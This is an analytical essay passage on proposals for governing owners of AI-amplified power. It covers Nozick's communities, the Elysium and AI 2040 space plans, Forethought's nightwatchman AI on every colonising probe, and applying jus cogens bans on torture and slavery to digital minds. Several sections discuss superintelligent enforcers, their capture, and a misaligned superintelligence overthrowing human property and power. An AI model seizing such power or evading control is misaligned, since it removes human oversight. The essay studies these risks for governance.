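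## Proposals for limiting what owners may do with AI-amplified power

No owner yet controls enough obedient AI to ignore every government, so nobody knows how well rules for such owners would work. There are only proposals, many of them blog posts. In most, owners run their holdings as they like, but a short code forbids everyone from doing a few things. The proposals differ on what the code should cover and who should enforce it.

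### Nozick's many communities

The American philosopher Robert Nozick supplied the model in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that the only justified state was a minimal one, a "nightwatchman" that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. In the last part of the book he tried to show that such a state could also be inspiring. People differ too much for any one society to suit them all, so they should be free to found many communities, each with its own rules. A community could do things the state could not, such as ban certain books or abolish private property, because its members had agreed to join and could leave. The state would keep the communities from attacking one another and protect the right to leave.

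Max Ramsahoye reworked this framework for advanced AI in 2026. Its appeal is that owners who agree on almost nothing else might still agree to leave one another alone, and with enough resources each could have plenty of room.

But the framework relies on people being able to leave. Nozick admitted that children were a difficulty, since they do not choose the community they are born into, and he thought they must at least learn about the alternatives. A digital mind (a conscious being that runs on a computer) could be much worse off than a child, because its owner could decide what it knows and design it never to want to leave.

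Nozick thought that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, whereas a peremptory norm against slavery applies even to people who consent to it. This difference would matter a great deal if owners could make minds that consent to anything.

### Elysium and the private hell

The Elysium proposal, posted online in 2024, takes separation further. A superintelligence would give each person a separate utopia, based on what that person would want after long reflection, and would stop people from interfering with each other's utopias.

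The obvious objection is that this would let a sadist fill his own region with people he had created in order to torment them. They would have no earlier home to return to, and no neighbour would be harmed, so the rule against interference would protect the torturer.

A defender could reply that hardly anyone would want this after enough reflection. But Carlsmith said nobody had yet defended this convenient hypothesis about human values, and a few exceptions would be enough to cause terrible suffering. The proposal could instead add a ban on torture, but then someone would have to inspect each utopia, and the owners would no longer be entirely separate.

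### How *AI 2040* would share out space

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, classes the accompanying plan for governing space as speculative.

The critical essay *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* describes how the plan and the scenario's epilogue would divide the universe. Everyone would receive a claim to resources in space, which they could later sell. The planners consider making people wait before selling, though they find even this somewhat paternalistic. They also consider releasing the resources in stages: 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on. The epilogue mentions setting aside 10 per cent for people who behaved altruistically. The planners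 worry that if people expect bargaining power to decide the shares, they will spend the most dangerous years of AI development competing for it.

The rules for owners include bans on slavery and torture. According to Forethought, a research group that builds on the plan, the plan discusses markets and votes as ways to decide which other acts are harmful enough to prevent, and how to revise the rules later. Forethought points out that none of these methods would work without some way to enforce decisions across the universe.

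*Contra AI 2040* objects mainly to letting people sell their claims to galaxies, because the rich would buy them up and the distribution of wealth in the decade superintelligence arrived could last forever. An owner with a thousand galaxies would have about a thousand times as much usable energy as an owner with one, and might live about a thousand times as long. The essay compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a small group took control. It suggests forbidding people to sell their claims, or leaving most of space for later generations to allocate.

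UmamiCuboid, a pseudonymous commenter, doubts that so many people would sell. Each person would hold about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the claims. But if sales did leave a handful of owners in control of most of the resources, those owners would have much more influence over any code of bans, and it would be much harder to make them obey it.

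If some resources are held back to be shared out later, people could clone themselves to collect more shares, as a reader of *Contra AI 2040* pointed out. Its author answered that the rules could count clones as one person. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman raised a similar problem about voting in their 2022 propositions on digital minds. They wrote that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate the production of such minds or give up one person, one vote. If owners could amend a universal code by creating voters, the code would not restrain them for long.

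### Claiming space too early

Some writers think it is too soon to distribute space at all. *Carving up the future* notes that Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the Americas within fifteen months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They had no maps, and Columbus insisted until he died that he had reached Asia.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* uses an imaginary treaty to make the same point. Suppose that in 1700 England had given up its claims in Canada in return for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. The other powers could not have known how much they were giving away, and they had no right to speak for everyone born since. In the same way, a country today might trade money or minerals for a large part of the universe. Under the essay's proposal, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would stop any probes that country sent to claim it. Forethought's *How to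 Make the Future Better* likewise includes keeping options open among its main aims, and suggests making any new global arrangements explicitly temporary as one way to do so.

Waiting is sensible if everyone waits. Otherwise the most impatient owners get the most, so a delay also needs an enforcer.

### A night watchman for Earth

*A night-watchman ASI* proposes a system meant mainly to keep the peace on Earth in the first years of superintelligence. A leading power or a coalition would build it, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. The system would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale biological attacks, but leave ordinary murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would warn Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, the system would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It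 would also block any rival superintelligence that might overpower it, while improving itself so that other AI systems could safely become more capable.

The author accepts that governments might demand exceptions, such as permission for China to invade Taiwan. This would be a major concession for a system whose main purpose is to prevent invasions. Changing the system's duties would need a consensus of the major powers, which would give each of them something like a veto. The rules would not name those powers, since a country that matters today might have very few people in a century.

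One commenter pointed out that war is currently the last resort when negotiations fail. If nobody can fight, the rules must specify what happens instead, and each power will judge the system by whether that outcome leaves it worse off. For property on Earth, keeping existing ownership is a natural answer. But nobody owns space yet, so the founders might have to settle the hardest questions before they could build anything.

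Another reader asked what the superintelligence would add. Governments can already make strong commitments, for example by threatening to use nuclear weapons against whoever breaks a rule. The reader suspected that they rarely do so because they don't know what they want to commit to. I think that is partly right, but the superintelligence could offer more than the ability to commit. People might trust it not to use its surveillance for other purposes, while they have good reason not to trust a foreign government to show the same restraint.

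### Why punishment would come too late

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the idea to other stars and galaxies, where distance makes ordinary law enforcement nearly useless. On Earth, governments deter crime by punishing it afterwards. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. A message to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take about 2.5 million years at the speed of light.

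Suppose an owner in Andromeda starts torturing people. Nobody in our galaxy can find out for 2.5 million years, and a rescue force needs at least as long again to get there. The torture will have gone on for at least five million years by the time the rescuers arrive, and they may still lose. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, the same advantage that protects peaceful owners from conquest also protects cruel owners from intervention. Each neighbour would also prefer to let somebody else mount the expedition.

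Some acts might leave nobody alive to punish those responsible. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a civilisation with advanced enough technology might be able to trigger its collapse into a more stable one, known as vacuum decay. This would destroy everything inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light, so no warning could arrive before it. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that anyone could ever do this deliberately.

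Owners might also race to seize unclaimed galaxies, burning up much of what they took just to travel faster. Such a race would favour the "locust-like" agents that Carlsmith described as a threat to the strategy-stealing assumption.

If each of a billion settlements has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, about a thousand of them will. Forethought therefore concludes that enforcement must be local and must stop violations before they happen.

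### What the nightwatchman AI would do

Forethought takes its starting point from a passing suggestion in the *AI 2040* space plan, that every probe sent to colonise another star should carry a superintelligent nightwatchman. It would work as follows:

1. The nightwatchman AI travels with the first settlers. If it set out later, it might arrive to find a rogue settlement already strong enough to defeat it. Slow probes and probes that cannot replicate themselves pose little threat and could go without one.
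2. It stays more powerful than anyone else in the settlement. To do this it monitors industry and checks that any new superintelligence is either loyal to it or unable to interfere with it.
3. It lets no dangerous probe leave without a copy of itself, and it stops probes that break the rules against racing.
4. It, or a delegate it trusts, audits how people use computing power and other resources, and stops prohibited activities.
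5. If people in distant settlements want to make a binding contract, it can enforce the terms. It might also collect taxes for public goods, such as research or defence against aliens.

The universal code would require people to respect property rights and forbid them to destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. Beyond that, settlers could govern themselves as they pleased. The ban on astronomical suffering is much narrower than the ban on torture in *AI 2040*, since an owner who tortured a hundred people would not obviously violate it.

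Legitimate authorities could update the code. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, each nightwatchman would adopt it. If scientists found a new way to destroy the universe, every nightwatchman would start watching for it. But an update would take millions of years to reach another galaxy, and as the universe expands, messages would eventually stop reaching the most distant settlements. The version that leaves with the first probes therefore matters most. Forethought suggests delaying expansion until people have thought carefully about the code and know which dangers are physically possible.

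Nightwatchmen would have to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over the whole future and all settlements, to be well below one. It describes billions of galaxies, each with millions of settled star systems, for a total of at least 10<sup>15</sup> systems. To keep the expected number of failures to 0.01, each nightwatchman could have no more than a one in 10<sup>17</sup> chance of ever failing. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software could achieve this, but formal verification proves only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification describes suffering correctly.

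### Forethought's own doubts

The first drawback Forethought acknowledges is lock-in, meaning that a bad code might become permanent. A code that is too broad and too hard to change could end moral progress, but rogue owners would be able to evade or rewrite one that is too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought considers it fortunate that no past government could fix its laws forever. A code from 1700 that protected property would have protected slave owners, and a future code could make the same mistake with digital minds.

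A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested letting people's resources grow tenfold at a time, with a pause after each step to see what had gone wrong. After about seven steps, everyone would have their share of the Sun's energy, before anyone left for other stars. This would not reveal every danger, but it would be much better than writing a permanent code without any experience of how very powerful owners behave.

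Another danger is that if all the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could affect every settlement. Using different designs would avoid this, but each extra design is another chance for a mistake. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, relying on a single design means a 1 per cent chance that every settlement is unprotected. With a hundred independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 63 per cent, although on average still only 1 per cent of settlements are unprotected. A single design is far safer if one rogue settlement can destroy the universe, but variety is better if the worst an owner can do is torture people on its own holdings, because it makes it extremely unlikely that every settlement is unprotected.

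The nightwatchmen would also have to conduct extensive surveillance. Forethought expects them to monitor large industrial facilities, and hopes they won't have to monitor individuals. That may be enough to catch someone building a superweapon, but torture could be much harder to detect. Forethought notes, in discussing trade between galaxies, that computers running blissful minds would probably look the same from space as computers running copies of a particular person. Computers running minds in agony would presumably look the same too, so an inspector would have to examine the programs.

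One way to limit the surveillance would be to switch the nightwatchmen off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. A catastrophe in one galaxy could no longer spread to others, and most of the people who will ever live might be born after that. Forethought concedes that switching them off would do nothing to prevent suffering. This is a serious drawback, because a cruel owner's victims would lose their only protector when nobody else could ever reach them.

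Forethought does not think any current government should have such power. It expects engineers will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably stick to a narrow task. If engineers can't guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the universal code, Forethought says it would probably oppose the whole proposal.

### What counts as torturing a digital mind

All these bans depend on an enforcer being able to recognise torture and slavery. Bostrom and Shulman's propositions help explain why this is difficult. They consider it plausible that consciousness depends on the right computations and not on biological neurons, though they don't confidently endorse every proposition on their list. If that is right, a program on an owner's server could be a conscious being with interests of its own. Owning the server would not entitle the owner to torment that program, just as owning a house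 does not entitle someone to torment the guests.

Governments have used the UN Convention against Torture's definition of torture for decades, but nearly every part of it is hard to apply when the victim is digital.

| Part of the legal definition | Difficulty with digital minds |
|---|---|
| The victim is a person | Nobody has a reliable test for which programs have experiences |
| The pain or suffering is severe | A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would live through almost three years in a day, and an owner could spread mild pain across a billion copies |
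| Someone inflicts it intentionally | An owner might simulate rivals in detail just to predict them, and the simulated people might suffer |
| It has a purpose, such as punishment or a confession | The owner may want only amusement |
| A public official is involved | The owner may live under no government |

A new definition of torture could quite easily drop the requirements that an official be involved and that the act have a particular purpose. The other parts of the definition raise questions that philosophers have not settled. Consent is also harder to interpret, because a person might agree to the torture of a future copy of themselves, who might then beg for it to stop.

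The *AI 2040* planners recognise some of this. When the AI Futures Project invited discussion of the scenario, a reader quoted their view that finding the exact limits might take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI". The planners ask what negative experiences are, and whether a painful experience might be acceptable if a very good life required it. The reader wondered why AI systems able to answer such questions would not also solve the rest of moral philosophy before anyone negotiated a treaty about space. One planner replied that relying on the AIs was basically the right approach, but that the scenario needed concrete details. The planner also agreed that AI systems might not become good at philosophy by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

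Slavery may be even harder to define than torture. The owners in these proposals are powerful because AI systems work for them without pay and cannot leave. If those systems are conscious, a strict ban on slavery would prohibit the labour the owners' wealth depends on. It might also prohibit the nightwatchman, whose makers would design it to serve for billions of years. If a mind that truly enjoys its work does not count as a slave, an owner could justify building contented servants of any kind. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe AI systems compensation for the safety restrictions it places on them and for the benefits they provide. Compensation would be fairer than nothing, but it would not give the systems a right to quit.

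A ban would still be useful despite these problems. Courts apply the existing ban on torture even though lawyers disagree about borderline cases. An enforcer could start with acts that would be wrong on any plausible definition, such as running an exact copy of a human brain in constant agony. Uncertainty about which minds can suffer is more dangerous in a permanent code, because any mind wrongly judged unable to suffer would be left unprotected forever.

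### Cruelty that the bans would miss

UmamiCuboid argues that laws against slavery and torture are "nowhere near sufficient", even if someone could define them, because religious fundamentalists and other fanatics would receive large parts of the universe. People living there could lose much of what makes life good without being tortured. Another commenter replied that the alternative was an all-out struggle over whose values should prevail, and that agreeing to live and let live had worked better than most other ways of ending religious wars. The commenter also suggested adding a right to leave.

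UmamiCuboid was not persuaded, and cited the American military withdrawal from Afghanistan as a case in which leaving others alone was terrible for women, half the population. The example shows why a right to leave matters, but also that the right means little if the ruler controls the border. A nightwatchman could protect that right if its code included it, but Forethought's three rules do not include it.

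Wei Dai also worried that believers could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful. Some would do this sincerely and others to prove their loyalty, and the practice could spread through imitation. Believers who did this would never change their minds and might never want to leave. The other commenter expected few people to do it and thought that even a strict religious society would produce much of value over a billion years. A rule could also require people to understand what they were giving up before making a permanent commitment. This would help adults choosing for themselves, but not children whose parents had already chosen for them.

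### Whether property would survive at all

Simon Lermen argues in *On owning galaxies* (2026) that this whole discussion rests on a mistake, because property rights last only as long as someone is willing to use force to uphold them. He describes these rights as entries in government databases and notes that people already often ignore them. He argues that a superintelligence that overthrew the existing system of power would have no reason to respect them. Lermen thinks that most goals such a superintelligence might have would leave no room for humans or their property rights.

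A reply to *On owning galaxies* distinguishes three possibilities. If AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything. If it pursues the moral good, it may redistribute everything. But alignment researchers currently aim mostly for systems that follow their developers' instructions, and something like property might well survive with AI of that kind. This argument seems right, and it is a reason to consider the proposals, though not to think they describe the most likely future.

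LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends liberal institutions, including property rights, against calls to replace them. Karl Marx also lived at the start of an enormous economic change and correctly identified some of its dangers, such as falling wages and concentrated power. LawAI argues that he was wrong to think a radical transition was necessary, because liberal institutions steered industrial countries away from the worst outcomes. But employers in those countries needed workers and governments needed soldiers, which gave ordinary people a great deal of bargaining power. Owners whose AI systems did all the work and fighting would not need workers or soldiers.

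Bostrom and Shulman also see the speed of digital life as a threat to property. If wars, revolutions and seizures of property continued at their historical rate, but on the timescale of fast digital minds, a human might have to survive an implausibly large number of them in one lifetime. They conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace.

The bans depend on that stability as much as property rights do. If nobody can protect an owner's claim to a galaxy, probably nobody can protect the people living there from whoever takes it. A nightwatchman could protect both, but it would then have the power to take everything itself, so Forethought insists on a guarantee that it would not.

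## Arguments from analogy: which features of the precedents carry over

A nightwatchman AI would have the strength the Security Council lacks, and no state has ever been subject to such an enforcer. The experience of states can therefore guide rules for AI-empowered owners only where the owners' situation resembles that of states.

### Legal writing on peremptory norms and AI

Some lawyers already apply peremptory norms to AI. Santiago López Rivera proposes a category of "Digital Jus Cogens" that would explicitly prohibit certain uses of AI, with a UN council to oversee them. He also proposes a human veto over high-risk decisions by algorithms. Emily Voss, of the University of Copenhagen, proposes a "Digital Law of Humanity", including a treaty that would bind companies as well as states.

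A new category would add little to the ban on genocide, which is just as illegal when the killer uses AI. Rules that bind companies would settle a question that courts have left open. The human veto would help when an AI system goes wrong, but an owner who wants an atrocity would not use it.

Others start from the right to life. The precautionary principle says that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing harm that may be irreversible. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this is a general principle of international law, and that states must therefore already regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, also hold that states must protect people from catastrophic harm by AI, citing the responsibility to protect. They think human extinction by AI would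 probably count as a crime against humanity, but leave open whether it would also be genocide.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi 2025) proposes that a state's AI agents follow its instructions but refuse to do anything that would breach a designated treaty. It leaves private owners' agents for later work.

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) comes closest to the question of sovereign owners, comparing the self-governing communities of an AI-rich future with states under the UN Charter. But the essay is about how cultures survive and spread, and it does not go through the features of international law one by one, as the table does. The table's last column gives the name of the writer who made the argument, or "inferred here" where this reference draws its own judgement from the record of states.

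| Feature | Weakness among states | With AI-empowered owners | Whose inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the list of bans | Only states' views count | Worse: fewer writers, and some victims do not exist yet | Inferred here |
| Who judges a breach | Accusers judge for themselves, or courts take years | Milder if owners accept inspection in advance, otherwise worse | Inferred here |
| Who enforces | A veto can block action | Milder with an enforcer stronger than every owner, but capture is worse | Inferred here |
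| Who is exempt in practice | Strong states and those they shield | Worse unless such an enforcer exists | Inferred here |
| When action comes | Usually after most victims are dead | Milder: machines can refuse or prevent the act | Maas and Olasunkanmi; Forethought |
| Whether victims can leave | Many cannot, though some escape and testify | Worse: owners could design minds that never want to leave | Ramsahoye |
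| How the list changes | Very slowly | Faster, but a mistake could become permanent | Forethought |

### Who writes the list

Governments decide which norms are peremptory, and the people those norms protect have no vote. Even fewer parties could write a code for AI-empowered owners, perhaps two governments and a handful of companies. Some of those the code most needs to protect would be digital minds that do not exist yet.

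Those who write the code would also have to persuade other owners to accept it. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) proposes an international agency to enforce a few "red lines" for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He calls international law's weak enforcement "a feature, not a bug", because stricter laws would have fewer adherents. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed giving an international body exclusive control of atomic power, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered instead to spread peaceful nuclear technology to countries that promised not to seek the bomb, and the IAEA opened four years later.

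Owners might similarly accept inspection in return for computing power or recognised claims in space. But they will bargain only while they need something from others, so the best time to make such an offer is before they become self-sufficient.

Treaty-following AI has a gap, because a government that intended to torture people would not choose a ban on torture as one of the treaties its agents must obey. The agents would therefore need a few peremptory bans that no principal could remove.

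Owners would not have to agree on why bans like the one on torture are right. The law review article *In Praise of Jus Cogens’ Conceptual Incoherence* argues that natural law explains peremptory norms best, and that lawyers' refusal to admit this has been useful. Governments that disagree about why torture is wrong can still ban it. They can also leave the definition of torture vague, because nobody will enforce the ban in borderline cases. Owners facing an enforcer that acts on every breach would care much more about the exact wording, which could make even a short code hard to negotiate.

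### Who judges a breach

An inspector with constant access to an owner's computers could reach a decision much sooner than the ICJ did over Myanmar. But whoever controls the inspection can falsify the results, whether that is an owner hiding an atrocity or a rival inventing one. Dividing the sensors and records among several inspectors makes both kinds of fraud harder, as long as the inspectors do not collude.

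Under Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal, the agent itself decides whether an order is lawful before carrying it out. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of legal frameworks for AI agents, objects that this assumes an AI system can reflect on legal questions and reach a decision. AI systems are getting better at legal reasoning, so I think agents will have more trouble establishing the facts than applying the law. An owner could tell its drones, as Myanmar told the ICJ, that the people in a village were insurgents. It could also divide an atrocity into small tasks and give each agent only one.

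A judge who may be wrong should prefer measures that can be undone. Alexander and Simon make this point about AI systems that might one day have rights, and would let governments suspend a dangerous system while preserving its state, as governments already quarantine people or detain them before trial. Deleting the system would be much harder to justify. An enforcer could similarly freeze an accused owner's weapons and factories during an investigation and return them if the accusation proved false. It would have to be careful about what it froze, since residents might depend on the same machines for air and food.

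### Illustration: a false accusation that pays

Suppose, using invented numbers, that stopping an abuse averts 100 units of harm, that an attempt succeeds half the time, and that the attempt itself causes 20 units of harm. If the accusation has a probability *p* of being true, acting averts an expected 100 × ½ × *p*, or 50*p*, units of harm. This exceeds the harm caused by the attempt only when *p* is above 40 per cent.

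Now suppose that the accuser also gains 15 by seizing the owner's holdings, whether or not the accusation is true. The accuser then gains by acting whenever 50*p* + 15 exceeds 20, that is, whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. The 15 adds nothing to the world's total, because the owner loses what the accuser takes.

When an accusation is between 10 and 40 per cent likely to be true, the accuser profits from an intervention that does more harm than good. Acting on a hundred accusations that are each 25 per cent likely to be true would avert harm of 1,250 at a cost of 2,000, and about 75 of the owners attacked would be innocent. The accusers would also collect holdings worth 1,500, so they would gain overall even if they bore the full cost.

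| Rule and accuser | Value of acting to the accuser | Acting pays when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Accuser gains nothing | 50*p* − 20 | Above 40% |
| Accuser keeps 15 | 50*p* − 5 | Above 10% |
| Accuser keeps 15 but pays 25 if the accusation is false | 75*p* − 30 | Above 40% |
| Accuser gains nothing and gives strangers' suffering a fifth of its true weight | 10*p* − 20 | Never |

Putting the seized holdings in trust for the victims, or returning them if there are no victims, brings the threshold back to 40 per cent. A fine of 25 for false accusations would do the same, but only if somebody could establish the truth afterwards and make a powerful accuser pay it.

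The last row shows a problem that a ban on gain leaves unsolved. Most governments care much less about foreigners than about their own citizens, so without something to gain they may not attempt a rescue even when they are certain of the abuse. India, the country that acted in East Pakistan, did have something to gain. If owners may not profit from rescues, a common fund should pay for them. A separate body, not the rescuer, should then apply the 40 per cent test and decide when to act, because a rescuer that pays nothing and cares even slightly about the victims would act on the faintest suspicion.

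A very strong enforcer may act too readily. If it succeeds 95 per cent of the time and loses only 2 by acting, intervention seems worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 2 per cent, and at that level nearly every owner it acted against would be innocent. The calculation has to include the harm to those owners, and if a wrongful intervention does harm of 30, the threshold rises to about 26 per cent. An enforcer that can inspect easily should do that first, and use force only if it finds evidence of wrongdoing.

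### Enforcement without a veto

Erika de Wet, in *Entrenching international values through positive law*, contrasts national legal systems, where certain constitutional norms rank above other law, with the international order, which has traditionally been horizontal and decentralised. An enforcer stronger than every owner would provide the central authority that such an order lacks, and no owner could veto a rescue.

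But the Council's weakness also limits the damage it can do. A government that captured the Council would still have to persuade others to lend it troops, while whoever captured a nightwatchman AI would not need to persuade anyone. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* warns that an entire military, and even the whole economy, could in principle be aligned to a single person. Its suggestions include restricting AI that would help with coups and buying military AI from several suppliers.

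Another safeguard would be to let several parties veto changes to the enforcer's instructions, but not individual rescues. A veto over instructions does much less harm. When a permanent member of the UN Security Council blocks action against a massacre, people may die within days, whereas blocking a change to the enforcer's code keeps its task narrow. But the same veto could also prevent a mistake in the code from being corrected.

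Without such an enforcer, owners would have to police one another, and the strongest would be exempt in practice, as nuclear powers are now. Suppose five of a hundred owners hold 80 per cent of all resources and nobody can coerce them. A rule that binds only the other 95 would cover a fifth of the resources. It would still be worth having for the people who live under those 95 owners, although the five could use it as an excuse to attack weaker rivals while ignoring it themselves. States rise and fall, and Bashar al-Assad eventually lost power despite his foreign protectors. But if the strategy-stealing assumption holds, the largest owners would keep their share, and their exemption could last indefinitely.

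A dominant enforcer would remove that kind of exemption, but the founders could still write exceptions for themselves into the code. The veto began in the same way, when the great powers made it a condition of creating the UN.

### Acting before the harm

The threat of punishment does little to deter an owner whom nobody can punish. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) makes a related argument about AI agents that break the law. If they are more capable than humans, it may be impossible to disable them, and the threat of sanctions may not deter them anyway. The paper argues that agents designed to treat the law as binding in itself are more promising, because they would tend to comply even without sanctions.

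A promise not to attack has the same weakness. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that no court could enforce an agreement between humans and AI systems not to destroy one another, because after a breach there would be "no one left in the aftermath to sue". They also doubt that humans could credibly promise to keep respecting an AI system's welfare as its abilities grew. An owner's promise to its neighbours is similarly doubtful if the owner expects to become much stronger than them, so any check on its machines needs to be in place before that happens.

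AI agents that refuse unlawful orders would restore some of the risk of disobedience that a tyrant escapes by replacing people with AI. This is an advantage over the precedents, since no treaty has ever been able to make an army refuse unlawful orders. The check would fail if an owner could secretly train agents that obey such orders, so inspectors would have to watch the training of new systems as well as the use of existing ones.

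By Druzin and colleagues' reasoning, uncertainty does not justify outsiders waiting to act when the harm may be irreversible. But a captured enforcer could also do irreversible harm, so the precautionary principle is also a reason not to build an enforcer carelessly. The principle supports early inspection much more clearly than it supports seizing an owner's holdings on suspicion.

Forethought suggests matching the strictness of enforcement to the danger. A few people evading galactic taxes would not matter much, but safeguards against destroying the universe must be extremely robust. Torture on one owner's holdings falls somewhere between the two, because an enforcer could survive missing a case for a while, but the victims would suffer until they were found.

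### Whether victims can leave

The case against Myanmar depended on survivors who had escaped. Ramsahoye treats freedom of movement as perhaps the most important test of a world with many self-governing communities, and thinks the present world does badly on it. AI could make this worse by policing borders perfectly or by letting rulers create members who have no wish to leave.

Ramsahoye would make non-interference conditional. A regime that traps its members would lose its protection, and others could use targeted, non-violent measures to open it up. This condition is practical because outsiders can usually check whether a border is open more easily than they can find out what happens behind it. But a closed border does not prove abuse. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote part of the essay, notes that the same barriers that protect a community from hostile influence also trap its members and suppress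 dissent.

A right to leave is also little use without somewhere to go, as the Rohingya in Bangladesh's camps have found. Digital minds would need someone to provide computers to run on, so the right would have to come with a duty to host them or a fund to pay for hosting.

Copying raises a problem that the drafters of refugee treaties never had to consider. An owner could release a copy of a mind and keep the original in torment, and a carelessly written rule would count this as letting the mind leave. A right to leave also wouldn't protect minds designed never to want to leave, so the code would have to limit the creation of such minds.

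### How the list changes

States change the list of peremptory norms very slowly, and courts sometimes try to change it faster. In July 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held, by four votes to three, that a peremptory norm forbids conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecosystems on which life depends. One regional court cannot accept a norm on behalf of the world's states, so the norm's status remains open to dispute.

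Nightwatchmen could adopt a new ban as soon as they received it, without waiting for governments to pass laws or train police. A bad ban would spread just as quickly, and nobody could disobey it. Losing the ability to disobey would be serious, because people have often improved the law by breaking it. Americans who hid escaped slaves in the 1850s were committing a federal crime, and perfect enforcement would have sent back every slave they hid.

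The temporary arrangements that Forethought favours would limit the damage from a bad rule, but an expiry date gives power to anyone who can block a renewal. The UN mission in Western Sahara lapsed in this way. An owner who wanted to torture people would only have to prevent agreement until the ban ran out. It would be safer to let the enforcer's wider powers expire unless owners renewed them. The core bans, and enough power to enforce them, would stay in place until a very large majority voted for a change.

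### Owners are not peoples

One objection to the whole comparison is that owners have no claim to be left alone comparable to a people's. International law protects states partly because peoples have a right to govern themselves, which the International Law Commission lists as a peremptory norm. An owner with a thousand galaxies is not a people, and its claim may rest only on having been rich when superintelligence arrived. *Contra AI 2040* objects to making that distribution of wealth permanent.

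Companies have an even weaker claim. Alexander and Simon explain that governments create corporations and may dissolve them by law, but merely recognise the personhood of human beings and cannot take it away. On this view, a company controls its holdings by a permission that the state can withdraw.

I think the objection that owners have a weaker claim to independence than states is largely right, but it undermines only their protection from outside interference. The prohibitions still apply, because if even a self-governing people may not commit genocide or torture, an owner certainly may not. Extending the rule of non-intervention to owners would give them a privilege that states hold partly on behalf of their populations. Outsiders might be entitled to intervene against owners for lesser wrongs than these, such as keeping children from any education.

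Some reasons for restraint still apply regardless of who owns the holdings. Interveners lie about their motives, and wars kill the people they are meant to save. Residents who joined a settlement freely, and could leave it, may also have a claim to govern themselves. That claim is theirs, not the owner's, so a rescuer should find out what they want.

The legal difference between a company and a people also matters only while a government can act on it. A state can dissolve a company as long as its officials can enter the data centres and its courts can transfer the property. Chesterman suggests requiring globally that every AI system's conduct be traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one state. For now, that would keep owners within reach of ordinary law, which can already forbid far more than peremptory norms do.
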